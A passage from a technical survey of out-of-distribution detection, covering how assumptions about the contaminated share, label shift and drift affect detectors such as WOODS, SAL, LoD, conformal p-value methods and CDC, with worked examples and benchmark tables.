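Any useful detector flags more of the deployment data than of clean ID data, so f − FPR is positive and a larger π gives a smaller calculated TPR. An operator who overestimates π will therefore underestimate the TPR and lower the threshold, so the true TPR will be at least as high as the target.

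Overestimating π can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose π is 10%, the operator assumes 11%, and the detector catches every OOD document at an FPR of 5%. It flags 14.5% of the traffic, which gives a calculated TPR of 91%. The operator wants 95% and lowers the threshold, but there are no more OOD documents to catch, so only the false alarms increase. The calculated TPR reaches 95% when the FPR is 45%. If the operator had assumed 20%, the FPR would have to reach 90%.

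Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues found a similar effect on six standard datasets, none of them text. Overestimating π by 0.2 to 1 percentage points raised the TPR by 1 to 5 points and the FPR by 1 to 34 points.

They suggest choosing the bound by inspecting a sample of the deployment data. In the earlier audit example, three OOD documents among 300 gave an upper limit of 2.9% for π. If π is really 1%, using that limit with a target of 95% would push the FPR above 90%. The operator would do better to accept a lower target. At a low FPR, the calculated TPR can't be much higher than the true π divided by the assumed π, so this audit could guarantee a TPR of at most about a third.

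A small π also requires much more data, because the calculation divides any error in f by π. If sampling error shifts f by half a percentage point, the calculated TPR moves by 5 points when π is 10% and by 50 points when π is 1%. The theorem requires about 7,900 documents in each sample for a 5-point margin at 95% confidence when π is 50%, 315,000 when π is 10%, and 35 million when π is 1%.

These numbers are pessimistic. In simulations with a target TPR of 98%, samples of 10,000 gave an average of 97.5% when π was 10% and 93.2% when π was 1%. With samples of 100, the averages were 90.7% and 71.0%.

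### Training a detector without knowing π

The operator can also use deployment data to improve the score itself. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, extended the approach of Blanchard and colleagues to neural networks with a method called WOODS. They call the unlabelled deployment data "wild" data, and train the network to

minimize the share of wild data accepted as ID, subject to FPR ≤ α and classification error ≤ τ

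The operator chooses the limits α and τ. The limit τ prevents the network from getting worse at its original task of classifying in-distribution data.

π doesn't appear in this objective, and with enough data it makes no difference to the answer. The share of wild data that a detector accepts is

(1 − π)(1 − FPR) + π (1 − TPR)

Among detectors with an FPR of exactly α, the first term is the same, so the detector that accepts the least wild data is the one with the highest TPR. Lowering the FPR below α doesn't help minimize the objective, because the detector then accepts more ID data. Suppose two detectors both have an FPR of 5%, and their TPRs are 60% and 80%. When π is 10%, they accept 89.5% and 87.5% of the wild data. When π is 1%, they accept 94.45% and 94.25%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.2, which random variation could easily hide in a small sample. Consistent with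 this, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the excess in missed OOD data grows in proportion to 1/π.

A network can't directly minimize a count of accepted images, so WOODS uses a smooth approximation. WOODS also increases a penalty whenever training breaks one of the limits by more than a small tolerance. The score is the energy, which is calculated from all the classifier's outputs and tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs even without any wild data.

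WOODS assumes that p_in hasn't changed and that π is above zero. It will be most useful if future OOD data resemble the OOD data in the wild sample. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested on images how much this resemblance matters. The ID data were small photographs in a hundred categories, and the table shows the share of OOD pictures, all of house numbers, that each detector missed at an FPR of 5%.

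| OOD images in the wild sample | π in the wild sample | House numbers missed |
|---|---|---|
| No wild sample (best of six detectors) | – | 57.5% |
| House numbers | 10% | 0.5% |
| Assorted images | 5% | 74.5% |
| Assorted images | 10% | 71.7% |
| Assorted images | 50% | 69.4% |
| Assorted images | 100% | 62.1% |

Raising π from 5% to 100% reduced the misses by 12 points. At a π of 10%, replacing the assorted images with images of house numbers reduced the misses by 71 points. With the assorted images, WOODS did worse than the best detector trained on ID data alone, which measures distance from the training data.

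WOODS can miss many OOD images even when the wild sample matches the test data. When the two contained different images from the same assorted collection, it missed 55.5% of those in the test at a π of 10%. House numbers form a tight group that a network can easily learn, while the assorted images are scattered and probably overlap more with the ID photographs.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tried a variant that relies more heavily on the assumption, replacing the energy score with one learned entirely from the wild sample. Across five kinds of matching OOD data, it missed 7.8% on average, compared with 11.5% for the original. They expected it to do worse when the OOD data changed, because it has no other score to fall back on, and some of their experiments confirmed this.

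An operator might not match even the favourable results, because the researchers used some clean OOD images for validation. To do the same in deployment, somebody would first have to find and label OOD data.

### Filtering out the likely OOD data

Some later methods first pick out the wild inputs that are probably OOD, then train a detector to distinguish them from ID data. SAL ("Separate And Learn") does this with gradients, as described in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024). A gradient here is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each network weight included in the calculation would change the network's error on an image.

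SAL trains a classifier on ID data and calculates the average gradient ḡ of the training images. For each wild image it calculates a gradient g, treating the classifier's own prediction as the correct label. It then finds the direction v along which the wild gradients lie furthest from ḡ overall, and scores each image by

(v · (g − ḡ))²

ID images should have gradients close to ḡ because the classifier already fits them, so the direction v should mostly reflect the OOD images. SAL keeps the images that score above a threshold set on ID data, for example one that 95% of ID images fall below. It then trains a second classifier to tell the kept images from known ID ones.

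The method works without π, but it requires p_in to stay the same, a classifier with low error on ID data, and OOD data that shift the gradients. OOD data that produced ordinary gradients would pass through the filter.

In tests with photographs in a hundred categories as ID data and pictures of textures as OOD data, the final detector missed between 5.6% and 5.9% of the textures for every π from 5% to 100%. The filter was less stable, missing 37% of the OOD images in the wild sample when π was 5% and 20% when π was 50%. When π was 5%, it also wrongly kept 3.1% of the ID images, so nearly half of the images it kept were ID, but the second classifier evidently still worked. If the filter had the same error rates at a π of 1%, only about 17% of the kept images would be OOD, and Du and colleagues didn't test whether the method still works at that proportion.

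Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoD*, object that SAL still needs a filtering threshold, which is hard to choose without clean OOD data. Their method needs no such threshold. It labels every wild image as class K + 1, where K is the number of known classes, and trains a classifier on all K + 1 classes. This label is right for the OOD images, which belong to none of the known classes, but wrong for the ID ones. If dogs are a known class, a wild photograph of a dog has a label that contradicts all the correctly labelled dogs, so the network's error on it stays high. The method averages each wild image's error over training, divides the images into two clusters by this average, and treats the cluster with the lower errors as OOD.

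LoD (loss-difference OOD detection) needs neither the OOD proportion π nor a threshold, but it assumes that the wild data form two distinguishable groups. The clustering step would produce two groups even if there were no OOD data. Geng, Li and colleagues tested π at 10%, 50% and 90%, so all of these tests included OOD data.

The methods were compared on matching and different OOD images. In the table, the ID data are small photographs of animals and vehicles, π is 10%, and each figure is the average share of OOD images missed at an FPR of 5%.

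| Method | Wild sample has the same kind of OOD images as the test | Wild sample has assorted other images |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 7.4% | 56.5% |
| WOODS | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| SAL | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| LoD | 0.5% | 5.7% |

The best detector trained only on ID data missed 10.3%, so SAL and LoD benefited from learning from a wild sample even when future OOD images differed from those in the sample. Outlier Exposure, an older method, did much worse than the ID-only detector, presumably because it treats the whole wild sample as OOD although 90% of it is ID.

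On the harder set of a hundred categories, WOODS missed 11.5% of OOD images on average with matching data and 54.3% with assorted images. The second figure is worse than the 42.8% missed by a detector that Du and colleagues tested with ID data alone.

Small differences between the OOD images in the wild sample and those in the test can also matter. When the wild sample's OOD images were cropped pictures from one collection and the test used resized pictures from the same collection, LoD missed 23.5% of the resized pictures and SAL missed 43.1%. An archive might have a similar problem if someone who sends it sheet music bought a new scanner.

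Even when the OOD data stay the same, they may be hard to separate from ID data. Geng, Li and colleagues treated 20 of the 200 classes in a photograph collection as ID and the rest as OOD. LoD missed 47.6% of the OOD photographs when π was 10% and 45.2% when π was 90%.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to documents. All the tests used images, and none had a π below 5%. Du and colleagues chose 10% as their usual π because most data in practice would be ID, but that reasoning supports any small π, including 1%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on photographs of plant diseases, calls WOODS's assumption about its data the most realistic of any method it covers, but its tests mix ID and OOD images in roughly equal numbers. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, extends the use of unlabelled data to text with HaloScope, which trains a detector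 of false statements on the unlabelled output of language models, but this is a different task from detecting documents from a new source.

### When the known classes change in frequency

All these methods assume that p_in stays the same. An operator can relax this by assuming label shift, where only the class frequencies change, as PULSE does for the known classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate this assumption with the example of pneumonia. An outbreak makes the disease more common but doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray.

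Under label shift, the classifier's mistakes reveal the new mix. Suppose an archive held equal numbers of invoices and letters. On labelled test data, the classifier recognized 90% of invoices and called the other 10% letters. It recognized 80% of letters and called the other 20% invoices. These four rates form its confusion matrix. If a is now the share of invoices and b the share of letters, then

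share called "invoice" = 0.9a + 0.2b

share called "letter" = 0.1a + 0.8b

The rates are the same as before because the documents within each class haven't changed. If the classifier now labels 34% of documents as invoices, then 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.34, so the true share of invoices is a = 0.14/0.7 = 20%, or one invoice for every four letters. With more classes, the same calculation uses matrices. If μ lists the predicted share of each class, q the true shares and C the rates, then μ = Cq and q = C⁻¹μ.

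This matters for OOD detection because the FPR depends on the mix of documents. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of invoices and 10% of letters, its FPR was 6% when the two were equally common and is 8.4% now that letters make up 80% of the documents. The operator can calculate this without labelling any new documents and raise the threshold to compensate. The same reasoning would have helped with the detector of AI-written text whose FPR rose with the share of bilingual pages.

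The classifier doesn't need to be accurate, but its predictions must differ enough between classes for the matrix to have an inverse. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors. In the example, the calculation divides by 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. If the classifier called 55% of invoices and 45% of letters "invoice", the calculation would divide by 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the share called invoices would become an error of ten points in the estimated share of invoices. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes alternatives, including one that penalizes large departures from the original mix and one based on maximum likelihood.

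Lipton and colleagues also require every class in deployment to appear in the training data. OOD data break this condition. Suppose 10% of the archive's documents are now sheet music, 18% are invoices and 72% are letters, and the classifier calls all the sheet music invoices. It then calls 40.6% of documents invoices, and the formula gives 29% invoices and 71% letters. These shares add up to 100% and look reasonable. The confusion matrix has no column for sheet music, and adding one would require a sample of sheet music.

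The methods for open-set label shift described earlier, such as PULSE, add one new class to the model. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out that PULSE needs no hand-chosen threshold, because it directly learns a classifier that separates the known classes from the new one. But errors can accumulate. Garg and colleagues show that the error in the estimated share of the new class depends mainly on how well the method has corrected the mix of known classes and on how few new-class documents fall in the region it treats as purely ID.

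The assumption that the known classes change only in frequency also matters. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that conditions sufficient to identify a new class under label shift are not sufficient when the known classes change in other ways. Drift can then be mistaken for contamination, as it was with Storey's estimator.

### Which assumptions matter most?

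The table ranks the assumptions roughly by how strong they are. All except label shift are made in addition to the assumption that p_in stays the same.

| Assumption, from weak to strong | What the operator gains | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment sample contains some OOD data | A score trained on those data | The score may not improve, but a threshold set on ID data still limits the FPR |
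| π is below a stated limit | A minimum TPR | The TPR may be below the minimum |
| Known classes change only in frequency | An up-to-date FPR | The calculated FPR is wrong |
| π has a stated value | The same minimum TPR with fewer false alarms | Too many misses or too many false alarms |
| Future OOD data resemble the sample | A TPR that lasts | The TPR may fall without warning |
| No new classes appear | The exact mix of known classes | The estimated mix is wrong |

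An audit can at least roughly check an assumption about π in a particular sample, but it can't check an assumption that future OOD data will resemble the sample, because those documents don't exist yet. The second assumption also mattered more in the image experiments, where large changes in π usually moved the share of missed images by a few percentage points or by ten or twenty, while a change in the kind of OOD image could move it by seventy.

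Those experiments measured misses at a fixed FPR, however, which understates how much π matters to someone reading the alarms. With a hundred categories as ID data and matching OOD data, LoD missed only 1.6% of OOD images at an FPR of 5%. At those rates, 69% of its alarms would be correct if π were 10%, but only 17% if π were 1%. The operator can train the detector without π, but still needs it to decide whether the alarms are worth reading.

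Operators can weaken the assumption about future OOD data by collecting a new sample every month, so that p_out has to stay similar for only a few weeks at a time. The detector then has to keep learning from its own traffic, which introduces new risks.

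## What can be guaranteed without assumptions about the out-of-distribution data?

Developers can avoid many of these risks by guaranteeing only how a detector behaves on ID data. They usually have thousands of ID documents but no reliable sample of OOD ones, so they can measure how often the detector raises false alarms but can only guess how often it misses OOD documents. A guarantee about false alarms can hold for every OOD proportion π and density p_out, even if an adversary writes the OOD documents.

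Such a guarantee also lets operators plan for false alarms in advance. At an FPR of 5%, an archive that receives 1,000 ID documents a day will have about 50 false alarms daily, whatever OOD data arrives. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that with an ordinary score threshold, operators typically don't learn the false-alarm rate until the system is in use.

### Comparing a new document with a reserve

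The simplest method is to score some ID data and set the threshold so that a chosen share passes. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) does this for translation and dialogue systems. One of its scores measures how far the system's next-word probabilities are from uniform, and another compares them with those the system produces on ordinary inputs. The researchers assumed they would have no OOD examples (such as Catalan sentences sent to a Spanish translator), so they set the threshold to pass at least 80% of ID data, which allows an FPR of up to 20%. They chose a low share partly because even carefully built datasets can contain outliers.

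Darrin and colleagues set the threshold on training data. A system may rate its training documents as more typical than new ones, so fewer than 80% of new ID documents might pass. Conformal p-values, which Storey's estimator also uses, avoid this problem because they are calculated from a reserve of ID documents that the developers kept out of training. With a reserve of 999 documents, the detector counts how many score at least as high as the new document, adds one and divides by 1,000. It flags the new document if this p-value is 0.05 or less.

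If 19 reserve documents score at least as high as the new document, its p-value is 0.02 and the detector flags it. If 120 do, its p-value is 0.121 and the detector does not flag it.

If the new document is ID, nothing distinguishes it from the 999 others, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument doesn't involve OOD data, so the result doesn't depend on π or p_out. It also holds however complicated the score is.

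The score can also be useless. With a threshold that passes 95% of ID documents, a detector that scored documents at random would have an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 5%. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) notes that on OpenOOD, a collection of image benchmarks, real detectors with thresholds that pass 95% of ID images can miss between 60% and 96% of OOD images.

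The 5% is also an average over all the reserves that the developers might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* gives the exact distribution of the FPR for a particular reserve. With n reserve documents and a target of α, it is

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down

With a target of 5%, 95% of reserves of 999 documents give an FPR between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With a target of 1%, the range is 0.5% to 1.7%, which is much wider relative to the target. A developer with only one reserve won't know whether it gives an FPR above or below the target.

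The same paper offers larger p-values that are valid for all but a chosen share of reserves. With 1,000 reserve documents and that share set at 10%, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. These larger p-values make the detector miss more OOD data.

### From one document to a whole batch

A fixed FPR doesn't control precision. In the archive that receives 500 OOD documents on each of two days and none on the other 98, every alarm on those 98 days is false. Limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) would be better. The FDR is the expected share of alarms that are false, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms.

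The precision formula needs π, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR without it. For a batch of m documents, sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ αk/m

Then flag the k documents with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

The procedure compares the number of alarms at each cutoff t with the most false alarms one would expect at that cutoff. If all m documents were ID, about mt of them would have p-values of t or less. Suppose that on a burst day all 500 OOD documents have p-values below 0.05. At a cutoff of 0.052, the detector flags these 500 and about 26 of the 500 ID documents. The procedure estimates at most 1,000 × 0.052 = 52 false alarms among the 526, or 9.9%, so it accepts this cutoff when α is 10%. The true share is 26/526, about 5%, and the estimate is higher because it treats every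 document as ID.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that the FDR is at most (1 − π)α, where π is the OOD share of the batch. On a quiet day every alarm is false, so the FDR is the probability that the detector flags anything. With α at 10%, the detector would raise alarms on at most about ten of the 98 quiet days on average, instead of all of them. Operators would then have much more reason to pay attention on the burst days.

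The p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same reserve. If the reserve contains few high scores, every new document gets a smaller p-value. The paper proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under this dependence, as long as the ID documents are independent of one another and of the reserve.

Other standard tests are less robust. Fisher's method combines all the p-values in a batch to test whether it contains any outliers. If the batch is three times the size of a large reserve, a Fisher test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

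An estimate of π can recover the unused part of the allowance. If the operator knew that half the batch was OOD, they could run the procedure at α/(1 − π), or 20%, and still keep the FDR at 10%. The cutoff in the example would rise from about 0.05 to 0.11, which would catch OOD documents with less extreme scores. When π is 1%, the level rises only from 10% to 10.1%, so knowing π makes almost no difference. The operator can also estimate π from the same p-values with Storey's estimator, and the paper proves that the FDR stays at or below α with this estimate.

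The procedure can also miss OOD data when they are rare. With 999 reserve documents, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in a batch of 1,000 with α at 10%, the procedure flags either no documents or at least ten. It flags ten if they all outscore the entire reserve, twenty if at most one reserve document scores as high as the lowest-scoring of them, and so on. If the archive's OOD documents arrived evenly, ten a day, the detector could easily miss all of them. A reserve of 9,999 would let it flag a single document that outscored the entire reserve. The guarantee holds at any π, but as π falls the detector needs a larger reserve and a better score to find anything.

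The FDR is also an average over batches, but an operator may want to know what share of today's alarms are false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper limits on that share for a single batch. These limits hold at every cutoff at once, so the operator can look at the results before choosing a cutoff. They also allow each OOD document to come from a different distribution.

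### The assumption about ID data

These guarantees require new ID documents to be exchangeable with the reserve, meaning that every ordering of the 999 reserve documents and the new one is equally likely. Drift breaks exchangeability. If invoices have changed since the developers collected the reserve, a new invoice may be more likely to score near the top. If 12% of current invoices would rank in the top 50, the FPR is 12%, and the developers can't tell from the p-values that these are false alarms. Visokay and colleagues' detector of AI-written text had this problem on bilingual web pages.

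If the developers know accurately how ID data have changed, they can give more weight to reserve documents of the kinds that have become more common. The FDR guarantee then becomes approximate. *Almost Controlled* (2026) calculates that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with weighted p-values can have an FDR of about 11.1% when the target is 10%. Drift can raise the FDR by much more if the threshold is not corrected.

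When the change is unknown, it may help to favour recent or similar data. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, do this for signals such as those from industrial equipment. They give each past score i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and use a bound from earlier work:

FPR ≤ α + Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

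Here d_i measures how much the probabilities of the whole sequence would change if the new score and past score i swapped places, and it is zero if the two are exchangeable. With 999 equally weighted scores and every d_i at 2%, a target of 5% gives an FPR of at most 7%. Nobody can observe d_i directly, so the bound is more useful as a reason to favour similar past scores than as a numerical limit on the FPR. Martinez Gil and colleagues choose weights that spread past p-values as evenly as possible.

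Smaller weights also leave less evidence, which raises the smallest possible p-value. If the weights add up to 99, that minimum is 1%, the same as with only 99 reserve documents.

### When the reserve contains OOD data

Refreshing the reserve with recent documents to handle drift also brings in OOD data, because recent traffic contains it. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this contamination usually makes the detector too cautious. Suppose 30 of the 999 reserve documents are OOD and have very high scores. They occupy 30 of the top 50 places, so the detector flags a new ID document only if it ranks in the top 20 among the ID documents. The FPR falls from 5% to 20/970, about 2.1%. The detector also misses more OOD data because its threshold is higher.

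For n₀ ID and n₁ OOD documents in the reserve, Bashari and colleagues prove that

FPR ≤ α − n₁ (1 − α − G) / (n₀ + 1)

where G is the average share of the reserve's OOD documents that score at or below the threshold. In the example G is zero. If G exceeds 1 − α, because the OOD documents score lower than ID ones, the bound rises above α and the guarantee can fail. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for particle physics. It warns that the FPR can also exceed its target if an adversary chooses the contamination, or if OOD data get into the sample used to train the score.

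An obvious way to clean the reserve is to delete its highest scores. Bashari and colleagues compared this with other approaches on three tabular and six image datasets, but not on text. The table shows averages over the image datasets at a target FPR of 1%.

| Reserve | FPR, 1% contamination | FPR, 5% contamination | OOD images caught at 5% contamination, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
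| Contaminated | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Highest scores deleted | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 highest scores labelled, OOD images deleted | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| 50 random images labelled, only ID ones kept | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All OOD images deleted (not possible in practice) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest-scoring images also removed unusual ID images, which lowered the threshold too far. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring images and deleting only the confirmed OOD ones worked nearly as well as using a clean reserve. Using a small, fully labelled reserve of 50 images detected no OOD images, because a reserve of that size can't produce a p-value as low as 1%. The theory behind the labelling method covers up to α(n + 1) labels, which is 50 for a reserve of 999 images and a target α of 5%.

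*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) explains when deletion without labels can work. The deletion rule must remove OOD documents much more often than ID ones. If 5% of a reserve is OOD, and the rule keeps 95% of ID documents but only 20% of OOD ones, the OOD share falls to about 1.1%. Among ID documents, the rule should also be unrelated to the detector's score, so that the ID documents it keeps still have typical scores. Deleting the highest-scoring documents violates this condition by design. Wang adds that a numerical guarantee after trimming requires independent evidence, such as a separate audited sample of clean data.

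### Correcting the threshold with feedback

Operators can also adjust the threshold as the data changes, if they find out when the detector makes mistakes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents such a method for prediction sets, for example a range that should contain a stock's volatility on 90% of days. An outcome outside the range counts as an error, and the equivalent for a detector is a false alarm on an in-distribution document.

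The detector uses a working level α_t in place of the target α, and updates it after each ID document:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 5% and the researchers' step size of 0.005, each false alarm lowers the working level by 0.00475 and each correct pass raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen passes therefore cancel one false alarm, so the level stays steady only when one in twenty ID documents triggers an alarm.

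Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting level. The proof makes no assumption about how the data change. It uses only the fact that the working level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, since below 0 the detector flags nothing and the level has to rise again. In the example, the bound is 19 percentage points after 1,000 ID documents and one point after about 19,100. When they tested the method on stock volatility, a fixed method's ranges failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges kept close to the 90% target.

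A long-run average can hide large swings in the FPR. A detector that flagged every document on one day in twenty and none on the other days would also average 5%. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) report a similar criticism that their original method may reach its target by overshooting in both directions. The best step size also depends on how fast the data change, which is unknown. Their newer method runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have done well recently, which gives guarantees over shorter periods.

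Stock forecasts can be checked against actual prices every day, but nobody automatically learns whether a document was ID. Counting every alarm as an error would avoid the need for labels, but it would hold the flagged share of all traffic at 5% instead of controlling the FPR. If 10% of the traffic were OOD, the detector could catch at most half of the OOD documents.

Controlling false alarms requires feedback only on flagged documents, because every false alarm is among them. A reviewer can read those documents and tell the detector which alarms were false, and the detector can treat everything that passed as ID. This counts missed OOD documents as ID, but the long-run FPR still can't exceed α/(1 − π), where π is the proportion of OOD documents. With α at 5% and π at 1%, that limit is 5.05%. This feedback doesn't show how many OOD documents the detector misses.

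*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for changing data typically expect the true label at every step, and studies what is possible when labels arrive only for some predictions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives guarantees when each label arrives with a fixed probability, which resembles a random audit. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that a delay in receiving labels matters only to the extent that the information is out of date when it arrives.

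Labels that include some OOD documents can also support limits on misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* uses expert labels to adjust the threshold so that the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID stays below a limit. *ASAT* (2025) also updates the score. Its guarantees apply while the distribution stays the same and the experts make no mistakes.

### Setting the threshold on contaminated traffic

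Without any labels, an operator can still limit the FPR under drift by placing a limit on π. The calibration procedure of Balachandran, called CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), sets the threshold on recent traffic without trying to work out which documents are ID. It starts from the fact that ID documents flagged by mistake are part of all the flagged documents. If the detector flags a share f of the traffic, then (1 − π) FPR ≤ f, so

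FPR ≤ f / (1 − π)

Flagging at most a fraction α(1 − π) of the traffic, where π is the proportion of OOD documents, keeps the FPR at or below α. Any upper bound on π works in place of the true value. The guarantee holds whatever scores the OOD documents have, and because the traffic is recent, it already reflects drift in the ID documents.

Suppose the target is 10%, π is at most 5%, and the operator has 4,000 recent documents. The detector may then flag up to 9.5% of the traffic. CDC subtracts a margin of about 2.2 percentage points for sampling error, at 97.5% confidence, and sets the threshold to flag 7.3% of the sample, or about 293 documents. It then applies this threshold to the documents that arrive next. With a target of 1%, the margin would exceed the allowance, and CDC would flag nothing.

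In the first version of CDC, the operator sets the maximum π as a matter of policy. Raising this limit from 5% to 20% only reduces the flagged share from 7.3% to 5.8%, whereas overestimating π by a similar amount could ruin a detector with a guaranteed TPR. Setting the limit too low also does little harm when OOD data are fairly rare. For example, if the operator assumes 5% and π is really 10%, the FPR is at most 10.6%.

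This safety causes CDC to miss some OOD data. If π and the limit are both 10%, the detector flags about 6.8% of the traffic, so it can catch at most 68% of the OOD documents even if they all score higher than every ID document.

The second version needs no policy limit because it estimates π from the traffic. It compares recent scores with the old reserve, applies Storey's estimator and adds a margin. The upward bias that drift gives this estimator is harmless here, since it only makes the detector more cautious. The estimate remains a safe upper limit, apart from a small chance of sampling error, if

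(1 − π) ε ≥ π κ

As before, ε is the amount by which drift reduces the share of ID p-values above Storey's cut, and κ is the share of OOD p-values above it. If π is 10% and ε is 5 percentage points, the condition holds if at most 45% of OOD documents have p-values above the cut. Without drift, it holds only if no OOD documents do. The second version is therefore not fully agnostic, because it requires a separation condition on p_out. The operator can't check this condition without labels.

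If this condition fails, the FPR may not rise much. Even if the estimate of π were zero, the FPR would be at most α/(1 − π), which is 11.1% when π and the target α are both 10%. But during a burst in which half the documents were OOD, this limit would rise to 20%.

Balachandran tested the second version on features from image, text and document models. The text tests used a film-review classifier and treated newsgroup posts and news articles as OOD. The main results cover 1,695 test runs in which π was at most 10% and drift had raised the FPR of an old threshold to at least 12%. With a target FPR of 10%, CDC's mean FPR was 4.2% and its highest was 7.5%.

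Its median TPR was about 67% of the TPR of an oracle threshold set with labelled current ID data. The figure was 68% for documents and 59% for text, and it fell as OOD data became more common, from 81% when π was 1% to 54% when π was 10%. Some of the gap to the oracle comes from flagging far fewer ID documents than the target allowed. Removing the margin from the estimate of π raised the median to 71% and the mean FPR to 4.5%. The 67% median is close to the worst-case ceiling for label-free methods when π is 5%, but these OOD data were easier than the worst case, so a better method might catch more of them.

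CDC also assumes that the recent documents are independent draws from the same mixture as later ones, which isn't true when OOD data arrives in bursts. Balachandran gives a version of the guarantee for bursts of limited length, but with 4,000 documents and bursts of up to 100, the sampling margin grows to about 40 percentage points and the detector would flag nothing. The ordinary version had a mean FPR of 4.1% in the 840 runs with bursts of OOD data, much better than this bound suggests.

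## How do fixed detectors perform when their assumptions fail?

The simplest detectors get no such corrections. Their developers train a score, set a threshold on the data they have, and leave both alone. This works as long as ID data stay the same, OOD data differ from them in the way the score measures, and the tests used to choose the detector had realistic proportions and correct labels. Researchers have tested detectors with each of these assumptions violated and measured how much performance drops.

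### ID data that spread out

Balachandran measured how outdated thresholds become in 96 text, document and image settings. Each setting pairs ID data with OOD data and uses an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called features. An input's score is its distance from its nearest neighbours among stored ID data.

The thresholds should have given a false positive rate of 10%. On in-distribution test data, the rate averaged 19.4% and reached about 40% in the worst runs. At the average rate, an archive that receives 990 in-distribution documents a day would get about 192 false alarms instead of 99.

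The test data were more spread out than the training data in each feature. A small increase in spread matters because the distance from the centre adds up contributions from many features. For example, a detector might flag the 10% of training inputs furthest from the centre. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, its false positive rate rises from 10% to 19.4% if the standard deviation of every feature rises by about 3%. With a single feature, the standard deviation would have to rise by about 27% to have the same effect.

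Shifting the old data to match the new average recovered none of the lost accuracy. Matching the true mean and variance of each feature removed about 75% of the excess false positive rate (FPR), which would bring the FPR down to about 12%. But an operator without labels doesn't know those true values, and with estimates made during use, the same correction removed only about 38% of the excess, leaving an FPR of about 16%. This is why Balachandran's CDC method sets a threshold without trying to describe the drift.

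The drift in these tests is a difference between benchmark training and test sets, not a change over time. Balachandran fitted the feature scaling to the training data alone, so those data probably looked more typical than new data would. Setting thresholds on data held out of training avoids this part of the problem, and thresholds set on held-out test data did have an FPR of 10.0%. Any later change in the ID data would still raise the FPR.

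Such a change doesn't require new kinds of document. Larson and Leach recount testing LayoutLMv2, a model that uses a page's text, layout and image, on the same pages as its developers but with different text-recognition software. Its accuracy was 88.7% instead of the published 95.3%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but when they ran two text-recognition programs on all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, one found 18% fewer words than the other. An office that switched software could immediately make its detector's threshold out of date.

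### A score that measures the wrong kind of change

Even with a correct threshold, a detector may respond to the wrong differences. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two scores on 14 pairs of English text datasets. One was a classifier's confidence in its chosen label, and the other was the perplexity of a language model trained on the same ID text. Both models were small by present standards, with fewer than 120 million parameters.

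In 12 of the pairs, the main change was in style or domain, such as from film reviews to business reviews, and perplexity did better than confidence on 11 of them. In the other two, the main change was in meaning, because the OOD texts belonged to classes the classifier had never seen, and confidence did better on both. The table shows the AUROC for six pairs.

| ID text | OOD text | Perplexity | Confidence |
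|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
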